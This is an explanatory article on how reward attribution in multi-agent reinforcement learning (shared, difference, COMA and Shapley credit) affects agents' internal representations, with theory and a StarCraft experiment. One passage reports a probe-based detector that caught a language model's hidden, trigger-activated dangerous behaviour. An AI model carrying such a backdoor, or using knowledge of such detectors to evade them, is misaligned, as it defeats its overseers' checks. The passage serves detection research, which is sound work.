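# How reward attribution shapes the internal representations of multi-agent learners

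## Reward schemes and the tools for looking inside agents

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, several programs called agents learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. Researchers apply it to autonomous vehicles, delivery logistics, network traffic routing and, more recently, groups of language models working together on a task. Agents learn from reward, a number that scores the outcome of their actions. When a team earns reward, the designer must decide how much each member receives, and the rule for this is called the reward scheme. Most research on reward schemes concerns which rules train better-performing teams. Much less of it examines how the rule affects the agents' internal representations, and whether an observer could tell apart the networks of two teams that learned the same task under different rules.

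### How an agent learns

At each step, an agent receives an observation, usually a partial view of the environment, and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule that turns the observations so far into probabilities over actions. For example, an agent that sees a fire might have a 90% chance of spraying water and a 10% chance of standing still. A neural network computes these probabilities. Learning adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units influence one another.

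Policy-gradient methods adjust the weights so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. In the simplest version, known as REINFORCE, the update is

g = E[ Σₜ Rₜ ∇ log π(uₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(uₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy chooses action uₜ in situation sₜ, and ∇ log π is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability. Rₜ is the return, the sum of the rewards from step t onward, with later rewards usually counting for less. E is an average over many episodes. Because Rₜ multiplies ∇ log π, reward determines how far and in which direction each experience pushes the actor's weights.

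The return is a noisy multiplier because it also reflects luck and everything else that happened after the action. Actor-critic methods reduce this noise by splitting the agent into an actor, which chooses actions, and a critic, which predicts future reward. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024) defines the advantage of an action as A = Q − V, where Q is the expected return after that action and V is the expected return from the same situation before the choice. If V is 0.8, an action with a Q of 0.9 has an advantage of 0.1, so its probability rises a little. An action with a Q of 0.7 has an advantage of −0.1, so its probability falls. V is a baseline, a quantity that does not depend on the action chosen. Subtracting it lowers the variance of the updates without changing their average.

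In a multi-agent system, each agent's environment includes other agents whose behavior changes as they learn. A common way to handle this is centralized training for decentralized execution. During training, typically in a simulator, the critic can use the whole team's observations and actions. After training, each actor chooses its actions from its own observations alone, without the critic.

The designer also chooses between one network per agent and one network for all. Balachandar, Dieter and Ramachandran (2019), in *Collaboration of AI Agents via Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two in a simple soccer game with three players a side. Separate networks let one player become a defender and another a striker, but each network learns only from its own player's experience, which scales badly to large teams. A shared network learns from every player's experience,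 and its agents can still behave differently because they receive different observations, often including an identity number. The choice also affects where researchers can find specialization inside the agents. Separate networks can have different weights for different roles, but agents that share a network have identical weights, so any specialization has to appear as different activity in that network.

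### Ways of paying a team

Shared reward is the default in cooperative work. Every agent receives the same team reward, whatever it did, so no agent can gain at the team's expense. However, Moghaddasi (2026) points out in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* that a useful action, a redundant one and one with no effect all earn the same reward. Working out which agent or action caused an outcome is called the credit assignment problem. A team that solves it badly may end up with lazy agents, which collect reward while others work.

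Individual reward schemes reward each agent for its own contribution, but they differ in how they measure it. In the StarCraft battles in *Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (Pais, 2026), each unit's share of the team's reward is proportional to the damage it dealt, and the shares add up to the team total. Moghaddasi's wildfire simulator has a "local reward" that counts the cells an agent treats on or beside a burning cell. Two agents that treat the same cell both get the full count, so the total reward isn't fixed. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) note in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* that individual rewards often fail to encourage an agent to sacrifice itself for the greater good.

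Counterfactual credit starts from a comparison with something that did not happen. Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, proposed to pay each agent the change in the team's result compared with a world in which the agent "had never existed". They named it the wonderful life utility, after the Frank Capra film. It is now better known as the difference reward:

Dᵢ = r(s, u) − r(s, u with agent i's action replaced by c)

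where r is the team reward, s the situation, u the list of everyone's actions and c a default action. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the second term as the team's reward without that agent, which comes to the same thing when the default is to do nothing. The second term does not depend on what agent i did, so any choice that raises Dᵢ also raises the team reward. The price is practical. Somebody has to compute the result that did not happen, usually by running a simulator again for each agent, and somebody has to pick the default.

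Foerster and colleagues designed counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, to avoid both costs. A centralized critic learns to predict the team's return for any combination of actions, and its predictions replace the extra simulations. The agent's own average behaviour replaces the default action. The result is the COMA counterfactual advantage:

Aᵢ = Q(s, u) − Σ πᵢ(u′) · Q(s, u with agent i's action replaced by u′)

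The sum runs over every action u′ open to agent i, weighted by its policy's probability πᵢ(u′), with the teammates' actions held fixed. The earlier "aristocrat utility" of *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* also compares an agent's actual action with its average action. COMA turns the team's single shared reward into separate credit for each agent when computing the update, so strictly speaking it is not a reward.

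The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the early 1950s as a way to divide what a group has earned. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. For N players:

φᵢ = (1/N!) · Σ [ v(those before i, and i) − v(those before i) ]

The sum runs over all N! orders in which the players could join, and v is what a set of players can earn. Two properties matter for credit: the values add up to what the whole group earned, and a player who never changes the result gets nothing. In *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021) brought the idea into deep reinforcement learning by replacing the actions of subsets of agents with a default and measuring the change in a critic's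 estimate. They sample coalitions because the exact calculation grows factorially with the size of the team.

Some experiments use a simpler rule, mutual reward, which pays both agents only when both act together.

These ideas are also used to train teams of language models. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, including SHARP and C3. SHARP adds a Shapley-style term for each agent to the reward for the overall task. C3 scores an agent by leaving it out, generally by having a language model simulate the run without that agent instead of actually carrying it out. Zhang rightly treats such a score as relative to that model, not as a measured effect.

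### Two agents and one fire

Suppose two agents stand near a fire. Each can spray water or stay idle, and the team earns 1 if at least one of them sprays. The default action is to stay idle, and individual reward splits the team's 1 equally among the agents that sprayed. For COMA, assume that each agent sprays with probability p and that the critic is accurate.

| Scheme | Both spray | Only the first sprays | Neither sprays |
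|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Individual reward (effort split) | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Difference reward | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| COMA advantage | 0 and 0 | 1 − p and 0 | −p and −p |
| Shapley value | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Mutual reward | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Two agents who both fought the fire each get a difference reward of zero because the fire would still go out if either one were removed. Likewise, in Moghaddasi's simulator, an agent earns nothing if it treats exactly the same cells as a teammate in the same way. Each agent's Shapley value is 1/2 because an agent adds 1 if it arrives first and 0 if it arrives second, and the Shapley value is the average over the two possible orders.

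When an agent's teammate is already spraying, joining in does nothing for the team. The agent's reward stays at 1 under shared reward and at 0 under the difference reward. Under the effort split or the Shapley value it rises from 0 to 1/2, so both schemes reward redundant work. If the teammate is idle, spraying raises the agent's reward by 1 under all four schemes. Shared reward and the difference reward therefore favour the same choices. They differ only in the teammates' contribution, which the agent cannot affect and which is noise in its learning.

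COMA subtracts that term too, but its credit changes with the policy. A lone sprayer earns 0.5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.1 when p is 0.9, because the baseline averages over the agent's own policy, which by then usually sprays. Two idle agents at p = 0.9 each get −0.9, whereas the difference reward gives them 0. The difference reward also depends on the default action. If the default is spraying, the lone sprayer gets 0 and two idle agents get −1 each. Zhang makes the general point that a different reference action defines a different quantity, so "credit" is ambiguous unless the reference is stated.

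The rewards agents receive depend on the task as much as on the formula. If the fire in the example went out only when both agents sprayed, two sprayers would get 1 each under shared, difference and mutual reward, and a single sprayer would get 0 under all three. An experiment on that task couldn't distinguish the three. The schemes give different rewards when work can be redundant or contributions are unequal, so a null result from a task with neither feature would mean little.

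### Reading a network's activity

When an agent's network receives an observation, each layer produces a list of numbers, one for each unit's activity. The representation is the list from which the network computes its actions and predictions. Each list is a point in a space with one dimension per unit, so researchers can study the geometry of these points, such as whether situations of the same kind cluster together. Effective rank measures how many independent directions the points use.

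A more direct tool is the probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from the network's activity. Pais's role probe is typical. Five allied units fight in each battle, and each belongs to one of three types. Pais freezes the trained network's weights, records its activity, and fits a logistic regression to predict a unit's type from that activity. The regression is tested on a team position left out of the fitting, so memorizing positions does not help. Because the three types are drawn at random, the chance level is one in three. A probe's accuracy is meaningful only when compared with chance. If one class makes up 80% of the cases, always naming that class is right 80% of the time, so a probe accuracy of 82% is almost no evidence that the activity encodes the class.

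Accuracy above chance on fresh data shows that the information is present and that a classifier of this kind can extract it. Researchers have often concluded more. Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes how good scores have been taken as a sign of a good representation, poor scores as a sign that the property is absent, and linear probes as a way to find the features that the network itself uses. Not all of these interpretations are sound. A poor score may only mean that the information is encoded in a form too complex for that probe. Conversely, a very flexible probe may compute a property that the network never computes.

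Even when a network's activity encodes a unit's type, the network may not use that information to choose its actions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner mechanisms of neural networks, lists claims of causal relevance as an inappropriate use of probes and recommends probing mainly as a source of hypotheses. Testing whether the network uses the information requires an intervention, such as erasing it from the activity to see whether behaviour changes, or copying in the relevant activity from another situation to see whether behaviour shifts to match. The survey also calls for control tasks, which show how well a probe can score by exploiting spurious patterns, and for repeated runs from different random starting points.

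Even when a network contains and uses a piece of information, the reward scheme may not be the reason. If each unit's type is part of its observation, for example, the network may pass the type along under any scheme. Crediting the reward scheme with structure that came from the agents' observations is the observation confound. Ruling it out requires comparing teams, because no probe on a single trained team can do so.

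Three further quantities recur in this research. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

The entropy H(X) is the uncertainty about X before Y is known, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If a unit is equally likely to be any of three types, the uncertainty about its type is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The mutual information is then 1.58 bits if the unit's representation determines its type completely, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Unlike a probe's accuracy, mutual information does not depend on how the information is stored, but for real networks researchers have to estimate it from samples. Like a probe, it does not show whether the network uses the information.

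KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

KL divergence is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. If one agent sprays with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.5, the divergence of the first from the second is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. In the other direction it is about 0.51, so the order matters. Action diversity, or D_act, is the average KL divergence between the action probabilities of pairs of agents, and it measures how differently team members behave. Computing it doesn't require access to the activity inside the network.

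AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures the performance of a detector that scores each case, for instance by how likely two agents are to be colluding. It is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three colluding teams score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two honest teams score 0.5 and 0.2. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is useful when positives are rare, because a detector that labels every team honest can be 99% accurate but still has an AUROC of 0.5. However, it does not determine what score should trigger an alarm, and when positives are rare, even a detector with a high AUROC can produce many false alarms.

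Barez and colleagues describe a simple detector that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for a language model with a hidden dangerous behaviour, which appears only when a trigger is in the prompt. MacDiarmid and colleagues used pairs of prompts containing a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered yes in one and no in the other. They averaged the model's activity over each set of prompts, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction in the space of activity. Scoring new inputs along that direction separated triggered from untriggered ones with an AUROC above 0.99, although the prompts used to find it contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. The limits of probes did not prevent it from working because detection requires only that the information be present, whereas attributing a pattern to the way a system was trained requires more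 than that.

### Changing only the reward

Does changing only the reward scheme change agents' internal representations when the task, observations and learning algorithm are held fixed? Pais poses nearly this question for individual and shared reward. Keeping everything except the reward scheme fixed is harder than it sounds.

Some reward schemes also change the learning algorithm. In Moghaddasi's study, switching from shared reward to the difference reward changes only the number each agent receives, but switching to the COMA-style alternative also changes the critic and how the advantage is calculated. If COMA agents develop different representations from agents trained with a standard method, the cause may be the credit they receive or the algorithm that computes it.

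Observations are also hard to hold fixed across reward schemes. An experimenter can give two teams the same sensors and the same map, but once the teams behave differently, they encounter different situations, and their networks have different histories to represent. The habits that one scheme rewards may also make its team more skilful, in which case a difference in representation could reflect skill rather than the scheme itself. Recording both teams' activity on a common set of observations helps with the first problem, and comparing teams of similar ability helps with the second. Even then, two runs under the same scheme will produce different networks, because training starts from random weights and involves random exploration. A difference between schemes can therefore be attributed to the reward only if it is larger than the differences among repeated runs of the same scheme.

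## What theory predicts a reward scheme will change

Reward multiplies the actor's updates and is also what the critic learns to predict. A different reward scheme can therefore make the actor's updates noisier, steer them toward different behaviour, or change the critic's target. Two schemes can differ in only one of these respects, so their effects on the actor and the critic have to be worked out separately.

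### Noise from teammates

Suppose each of n agents picks 0 or 1, and the team reward is the sum of the picks. Each agent has one weight, θ, and picks 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). We take θ = 0, so this probability is 1/2. If agent i's pick is aᵢ, then ∇ log π is aᵢ minus the probability of picking 1, or aᵢ − 1/2. We call this xᵢ, and it is either +1/2 or −1/2.

Under shared reward the expected team reward is n/2. Subtracting it leaves the sum of all the x's, so agent i's gradient estimate is

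gᵢ = xᵢ · (x₁ + … + xₙ) = xᵢ² + xᵢ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ = 1/4 + xᵢ · Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ

The 1/4 is the effect of the agent's own pick. The remaining term comes from the teammates. It averages zero because the picks are independent, so the mean of gᵢ is 1/4. Its variance is

E[xᵢ²] · E[(Σⱼ≠ᵢ xⱼ)²] = 1/4 · (n − 1)/4 = (n − 1)/16

Under individual reward, the agent receives only aᵢ. Subtracting the expected value of 1/2 leaves xᵢ, so gᵢ = xᵢ² = 1/4 with zero variance. Exact counterfactual credit gives the same result. In the COMA advantage, the teammates' picks appear in both terms and cancel, leaving aᵢ − 1/2, or xᵢ. A difference reward with a default pick of 0 equals aᵢ, and subtracting its expected value also leaves xᵢ.

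With five agents, the shared-reward estimate has a mean of 1/4 and a standard deviation of 1/2, so the noise is twice the signal. The estimate is negative with probability 5/16, so nearly a third of single-episode updates make the better pick less likely. This never happens under the other two schemes. Defining the team reward as the average of the picks instead of the sum divides both the mean and the standard deviation by n, so their ratio stays the same.

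The zero variance occurs only with the 50–50 policy. When every agent picks 1 with probability 0.9, an agent's own exploration contributes a variance of about 0.058 under all three schemes, and four teammates add about 0.032 under shared reward. In *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021) proved more generally that the excess variance from using the team's joint value grows linearly with the number of agents, and that COMA's baseline reduces the noise from the other agents but not from the agent's own exploration.

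Yang and Liu (2026) argue in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* that COMA, difference rewards and similar counterfactual methods still carry noise that grows with team size, because they extract each agent's credit from a shared return. This is not true of exact credit in the sum game, but it is a reasonable concern about learned credit. Kuba and colleagues assume a critic that gives exact values, whereas a real critic learns from the same noisy returns as the agents. An intermediate option is for each agent to drop only the value terms that its actions do not affect. *Structured Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives upper and lower bounds on how much this reduces variance.

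*Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) measured the effect in language models. Several agents answer a school mathematics problem, a router chooses one answer, and only that answer earns reward. The paper's "removal" signal for each agent subtracts an estimate of what the team would have earned without that agent. Before training, the signal's noise relative to shared reward was 0.41 with three agents, 0.15 with six and 0.09 with nine.

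Lower noise did not always help. In training with three agents, a related low-noise signal raised accuracy by 0.033, compared with 0.046 for shared reward, a difference too small to distinguish in seven runs. With nine agents, Ben-Gal and Tong gave identical copies of an agent the same starting weights, prompts and rewards, and varied only the signal. Because the router picked at random, the expected update was the same for every copy. The removal signal beat shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. At one learning rate, 4 of 10 copies trained on shared reward collapsed, while none trained on the removal signal did.

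That experiment measured accuracy, not internal activity, but its design isolates the effect of noise. If two schemes differ only in noise, the noisier one should learn more slowly and vary more from run to run, and its representations may look less developed after a fixed amount of training. Averaging over m episodes divides the variance by m, so a difference in representations caused only by noise should shrink as the batches grow. If a difference remains after long training with large batches, noise alone doesn't explain it.

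### Factoredness and learnability

In the sum game, all three schemes push each agent in the same direction because each pick affects only its own term in the sum. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, by Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari, uses two concepts that cover the general case. A set of rewards is factored if, with everyone else's actions held fixed, each agent's reward ranks its possible actions in the same order as the team's reward does. Learnability is a signal-to-noise ratio, equal to how much an agent's reward changes with its own action divided by how much it changes with everyone else's.

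Shared reward is factored because each agent's reward is the team's, but its learnability is poor in large teams. In the sum game, an agent that switches from 0 to 1 changes the shared reward by 1, while its teammates' picks give that reward a standard deviation of √(n − 1)/2. Learnability is the ratio of the two, 2/√(n − 1), which is 1 for five agents and 0.2 for 101. Under individual reward, teammates' picks don't affect an agent's reward, so the denominator is zero and learnability is infinite.

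Difference rewards are also factored, because the term they subtract does not depend on the agent's own action. They can also be far more learnable. In one test by Wolpert and colleagues, each agent chose a bin for one of 20 items, and the agents together tried to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with a difference reward used 3.3 bins on average, while agents with a shared reward used 7.8.

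A reward scheme usually cannot be both perfectly factored and perfectly learnable. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* explains that perfect learnability requires an agent's reward to depend only on its own action, but in most tasks the best action for the team depends on what the other agents are doing. Individual reward therefore tends to be more learnable but less factored. For instance, the effort split in the fire example rewards redundant work.

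Ben-Gal and Tong analyze the bias that arises when only the agent whose answer the router chose gets the reward. Suppose two agents both have the right answer and the router picks the first agent's 80% of the time. Removing the first agent would change nothing, so its contribution is 0, yet its average reward is 0.8. They prove that the bias in the agent's gradient equals the gradient of the reward it takes from its competitors. More training, even without noise, would not correct this bias, because the agent would only get better at being chosen.

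The strongest prediction for actors is therefore that any lasting difference between those trained on shared reward and those trained on difference rewards should be small, because both schemes favour the same behaviour. Individual reward can favour different behaviour, and its actors can then use different information, such as which teammate is about to collect credit. The damage-based shares that Pais used in StarCraft could have this effect, since a unit can raise its share by finishing off an enemy that a teammate would have killed anyway.

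### What each network has to represent

Critics can differ even when the agents' behaviour doesn't. In an example with two agents, each has a state sᵢ that is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each chooses an action aᵢ of 0 or 1. The state is private in that it scales only that agent's earnings, so choosing 1 earns sᵢ and choosing 0 earns nothing. The team reward is s₁a₁ + s₂a₂. Every network receives both states as input, because otherwise a network might fail to represent the partner's state only because it never received it.

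The best policy is the same under individual, shared and counterfactual credit. Each actor picks 1 when its own state is +1, and no actor needs to know its partner's state.

While the agents still pick at random, a critic trained on agent 1's individual reward should predict s₁/2, and ignoring s₂ doesn't increase its error. A critic trained on shared reward should predict (s₁ + s₂)/2, and one that ignores s₂ has an avoidable squared error of 1/4. The difference between the critics remains as the agents improve. Once both agents play perfectly, the individual critic predicts whether s₁ is +1, and the shared critic predicts how many of the two states are +1.

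How much information about the partner the shared critic must encode depends on what counts as a sufficient representation. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) defines an optimal representation as one that distinguishes the fewest situations among those that allow the lowest possible loss. By that standard, the shared critic needs to represent only the sum of the states. The sum is −2, 0 or +2 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. It carries half a bit of information about s₂, out of a possible one bit.

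A COMA critic needs more information because it has to predict the team's result for any combination of picks. That result is s₁ if only agent 1 picks 1 and s₂ if only agent 2 does, so a network that encodes the states before it takes in the picks has to keep both states in full. But the partner's term cancels when COMA computes agent 1's advantage, so the actor doesn't need it.

If an agent's actor and critic share one encoder, that encoder must represent what both of them need. Under shared reward, the actor needs s₁ and the critic needs the sum, which together determine s₂. The table shows the minimum information about the partner's state, in bits, that each part of agent 1 must encode.

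| Part of the agent | Individual reward | Shared reward | COMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate actor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate critic | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One encoder for actor and critic | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Different methods of counterfactual credit lead to different predictions. If a simulator computes the difference reward and agent 1's critic learns to predict that reward directly, the target is again s₁/2 and the entries match those for individual reward. The 1s in the last column come from COMA's central critic, not from comparing an outcome with an alternative.

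Evidence from single agents suggests that real networks specialize in this way. Garcin and colleagues trained agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and compared a shared encoder with separate networks for actor and critic. With PPO, a standard actor-critic algorithm, the separate critic's representations held 41% more information about future reward than the shared encoder's and 35% more about which level the agent was in. The separate actor's held 20% less information about the level. The actor's representations of successive moments held 23% more information about the action taken between them, while the critic's held 48% less. A probe on a shared encoder measures the actor's and critic's features together, so a study that finds no effect of the reward scheme there may have missed one in the critic.

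The separation is incomplete. The actor's information about future reward also rose, by 37%, although nothing trained the actor to predict reward. Garcin and colleagues traced this rise to the data, because the critic's predictions affect the policy's updates, and the policy then visits situations that contain more information about value. The actor extracted nearly the same share of the available information as before. In a team, a reward scheme could affect the actor's representation in the same way.

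The table also lists only the minimum a network must encode, and networks can encode more. Even random, untrained weights preserve much of the input, so a critic trained on individual reward may well encode its partner's state without using it. Theory predicts more pressure to encode that state under shared reward, and an experiment should compare trained networks with untrained ones to isolate the effect of that pressure.

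Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, found a related conflict in single-agent counterfactual credit assignment. Their method estimates how much an action changed the chance of reaching a rewarding outcome. In a simplified setting, they proved that the variance of the gradient is lowest when the outcome is described only by its reward. With a more detailed description, almost every action leads to a slightly different outcome and so appears to have contributed to the reward. But a policy needs detail to choose good actions, so a network that computes credit and a network that acts can benefit from representing the same situation differently.

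### How value prediction shapes features

These arguments concern what a critic needs, which is not the same as what training produces. Work on value prediction in single agents helps close the gap. The usual model writes the predicted values as V = Φw, where each row of the matrix Φ holds the network's features for one state and w holds the weights of the output layer. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, study how Φ changes under temporal-difference learning, in which the critic adjusts each prediction toward the next reward plus its own prediction for the next state:

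dΦ/dt = α · (R + γPΦw − Φw) · wᵀ

R is the expected reward in each state, P the probabilities of moving between states, γ the discount on later rewards and α the learning rate. The term in brackets is the prediction error in each state. Changing the reward scheme changes R directly, but it changes P only if it changes how the agents behave.

When rewards are rare, the critic can achieve low error with predictions near zero. The output weights w then shrink, and because w multiplies the whole feature update, the features stop changing. This could matter for difference rewards, which are zero whenever teammates duplicate each other's work. A critic trained on such a reward may have poorly developed features because it has little to predict, not because it has learned to ignore its teammates.

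Lyle and Rowland also show that a value function trained by temporal-difference learning encodes information about how states follow one another, even without any reward. This favours similar representations across reward schemes, because the dynamics of the task are the same whichever agents are rewarded. In their model, the effect disappears when the critic learns from complete returns instead of its own next prediction.

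In *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study a critic with one hidden layer in an artificial family of single-agent tasks. They prove that one update aligns the hidden features with the signal in the value target if that signal is strong enough. The expected response to the signal is then 2(d + 1) times as large as when only the output layer learns, where d is the number of dimensions in the observation. Even inaccurate predictions for later stages can train useful features for earlier stages that have no reward of their own. If this carries over to teams, a difference between reward schemes could appear early in training, long before the critics are accurate.

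### When no trace should appear

If two schemes favour the same policy, their actors should converge on the same information. A scheme can redistribute reward substantially without changing which policy is favoured. In *TAR²*, Kapoor, Tessera and colleagues (2025) divide a team's end-of-episode reward among agents and time steps, and argue that this preserves both the optimal policies and the direction of the gradient. Their proof relies on potential-based shaping, in which the extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for some function Φ of the state (not the feature matrix above). Over an episode these terms cancel except at the ends, so they can't make a worse policy earn more than a better one. Shares that only add up to the team's total can change which policy is favoured, as the effort split shows. Even when the policies are identical, the critics can differ,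 as they do in the private-state example.

A reward scheme is also unlikely to leave a trace when the information is useful under every scheme. For example, an agent needs to know its own state to choose an action, whichever agent receives the reward. If a job required two agents, effort carried a penalty and the partner could work only in state +1, an agent would also need to know its partner's state to avoid wasting effort under any scheme that rewards finished jobs.

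Finally, the input may supply the information directly, which creates the observation confound. Pais recommends avoiding this by testing roles that persist over time but do not appear in the observations. The inputs must still contain indirect evidence of the role, because no reward scheme can make a network represent something that none of its inputs, past or present, depend on. A sensitive test would use a role that an agent can infer from its history but that is useful to infer under only one of the schemes.

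### The compression hypothesis

The private-state example suggests that shared reward adds information to a critic. Pais tests the rival hypothesis that it removes information. If every agent gets the same feedback, training does less to make the network distinguish between agents, and the network may compress its representations until they can no longer encode distinct roles. The hypothesis is motivated partly by behaviour. Pais cites reports from Neural MMO, a game environment for large populations of agents, that teams with shared rewards adopted uniform strategies where complementary roles would have been useful.

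The best theoretical support comes from *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues, 2019). A network that has to predict only one value function needs only one feature, the value itself. If it has to predict a set of value functions with a limited number of features, the best features span the set's leading principal components, the directions along which those functions vary most.

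The same reasoning applies to a central critic with one output for each of five agents, each with a private state as before. Under individual reward, the critic must predict five unrelated quantities, s₁/2 to s₅/2, which takes five independent directions and five bits of information. Under shared reward, all five outputs are the same sum, which carries only about 2.2 bits. One direction is enough to represent it, so the effective rank of the minimal representation falls from 5 to 1. Lyle and Rowland's equation suggests a change in the same direction, because each output contributes its own w to the features' update, and outputs with the same target vary less in how they change the features.

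The two predictions only appear to conflict, because they concern different networks. When each agent has its own critic, shared reward requires each critic to take account of the other agents' states. A single critic that predicts every agent's reward can instead merge the agents' states when the reward is shared. If an experimenter doesn't specify which network is under study, either result could be counted as a success for theory.

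Pais's StarCraft agents fit neither description exactly. One network processes each agent's own observation and has a single value output, so there is only one value function to learn under either scheme. The compression hypothesis can still be stated for this design. Shared reward trains the critic to output the same number for all five agents at any given moment, so the differences between them are irrelevant to that target, whereas individual reward trains it to output different numbers for agents that contribute differently. Pais divides effective rank by the number of agents, n, and expects a ceiling of k/n for a network that cleanly separates k roles and about 1/n for one that has collapsed to a single direction. With three unit types and five agents, those values are 0.6 and 0.2.

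The prediction of compression may not hold in this design because the actor and critic share an encoder. If different unit types need to fight differently, the actor needs to distinguish them even when the critic does not. Compression should then be strongest in a critic with its own encoder, and weak or absent in a shared encoder.

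## Experiments comparing individual and shared reward

In July 2026, Pais and Higgins published the most direct test so far of the compression hypothesis. They trained teams on the same StarCraft battles under individual and shared reward, then compared the teams' internal activity and behaviour. The reward scheme had almost no effect on the activity and may have had a small effect on the behaviour. An earlier version of the project had reported large effects on both, probably because its teams had barely learned to play.

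### Measuring geometry and behaviour

To compute effective rank, researchers stack representations as the rows of a matrix, for example with one row per agent. Singular value decomposition splits the matrix into perpendicular directions and gives each direction a singular value, σₖ, that measures its strength. The usual definition of effective rank is

EffRank = exp( −Σ pₖ log pₖ ), where pₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

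The effective rank (EffRank) equals m when m directions are equally strong and is close to 1 when one direction dominates. Pais and Higgins divide it by the number of agents, n, to get EffRank/n.

Suppose five agents fill three roles, with two agents in each of the first two roles and one in the third. Agents in the same role share a representation of length 1, which is perpendicular to those of the other roles. The singular values are √2, √2 and 1, which gives an effective rank of about 2.96 and an EffRank/n of 0.59, just below the maximum of 0.6 for three roles.

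D_act measures behaviour instead. For agents that share a policy π, it is

D_act = 1/(n(n − 1)) · Σ D( π(· | oᵢ) ‖ π(· | oⱼ) )

The sum runs over all ordered pairs of different agents, and π(· | oᵢ) gives agent i's action probabilities given its own observation oᵢ. The result is averaged over many moments of play. For two agents that spray water with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5, D_act is 0.44, the average of the divergences in the two directions.

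D_act also rises when agents become more confident. If one agent goes left with probability 0.7 and another goes right with probability 0.7, their D_act is 0.34. If both probabilities rise to 0.9, D_act rises to 1.76, although each agent still prefers the same action. Training usually makes policies more confident, so a team that learns faster can have a higher D_act without having more distinct roles.

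The third measure is the accuracy of the role probe, which Pais and Higgins test on a team position they left out when fitting it. A high score therefore means that the network encodes a unit's type in much the same way at every position.

### The StarCraft experiment

Pais and Higgins trained a team of five units to fight five enemies in SMACv2, a benchmark built on the game StarCraft II. They trained the team for 4 million steps with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO. All five allied units share one recurrent network, which carries a memory from each step to the next, so two units can differ only in what they have observed during the battle.

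A unit's observation normally includes its own type, which creates the observation confound. To control for it, Pais and Higgins tested each reward scheme both on teams that could see unit types and on teams that had them masked. They ran each combination three times, with different random seeds.

| Unit type | Measure | Individual reward | Shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | EffRank/n | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.31 ± 0.03 |
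| Visible | Probe accuracy | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.05 |
| Visible | D_act | 1.23 ± 0.06 | 1.07 ± 0.20 |
| Masked | EffRank/n | about 0.3 | about 0.3 |
| Masked | Probe accuracy | 0.49 | 0.49 |

Masking the unit's type lowers the probe's accuracy by about 0.25 under both reward schemes, which is five times the spread between runs. Switching the reward scheme changes accuracy by 0.02 when the type is visible and not at all when it is masked. Pais and Higgins conclude that the geometry of the representations depends on the observation and not on the reward. With the type masked, the probe's accuracy is still 0.16 above chance (one in three), presumably because a unit's type affects how it moves and how well it survives, and a network with memory can pick up this evidence during a battle.

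If the ± figures are standard deviations over the three runs per scheme, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in visible-type probe accuracy (individual minus shared) is −0.13 to +0.09. This rules out a collapse to chance under shared reward, but shared reward could still lower accuracy by several points. The result also fits the theoretical prediction of little or no compression in an encoder that the actor and critic share. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a working team's representations keep role information under shared reward, but only weak evidence about a separate critic.

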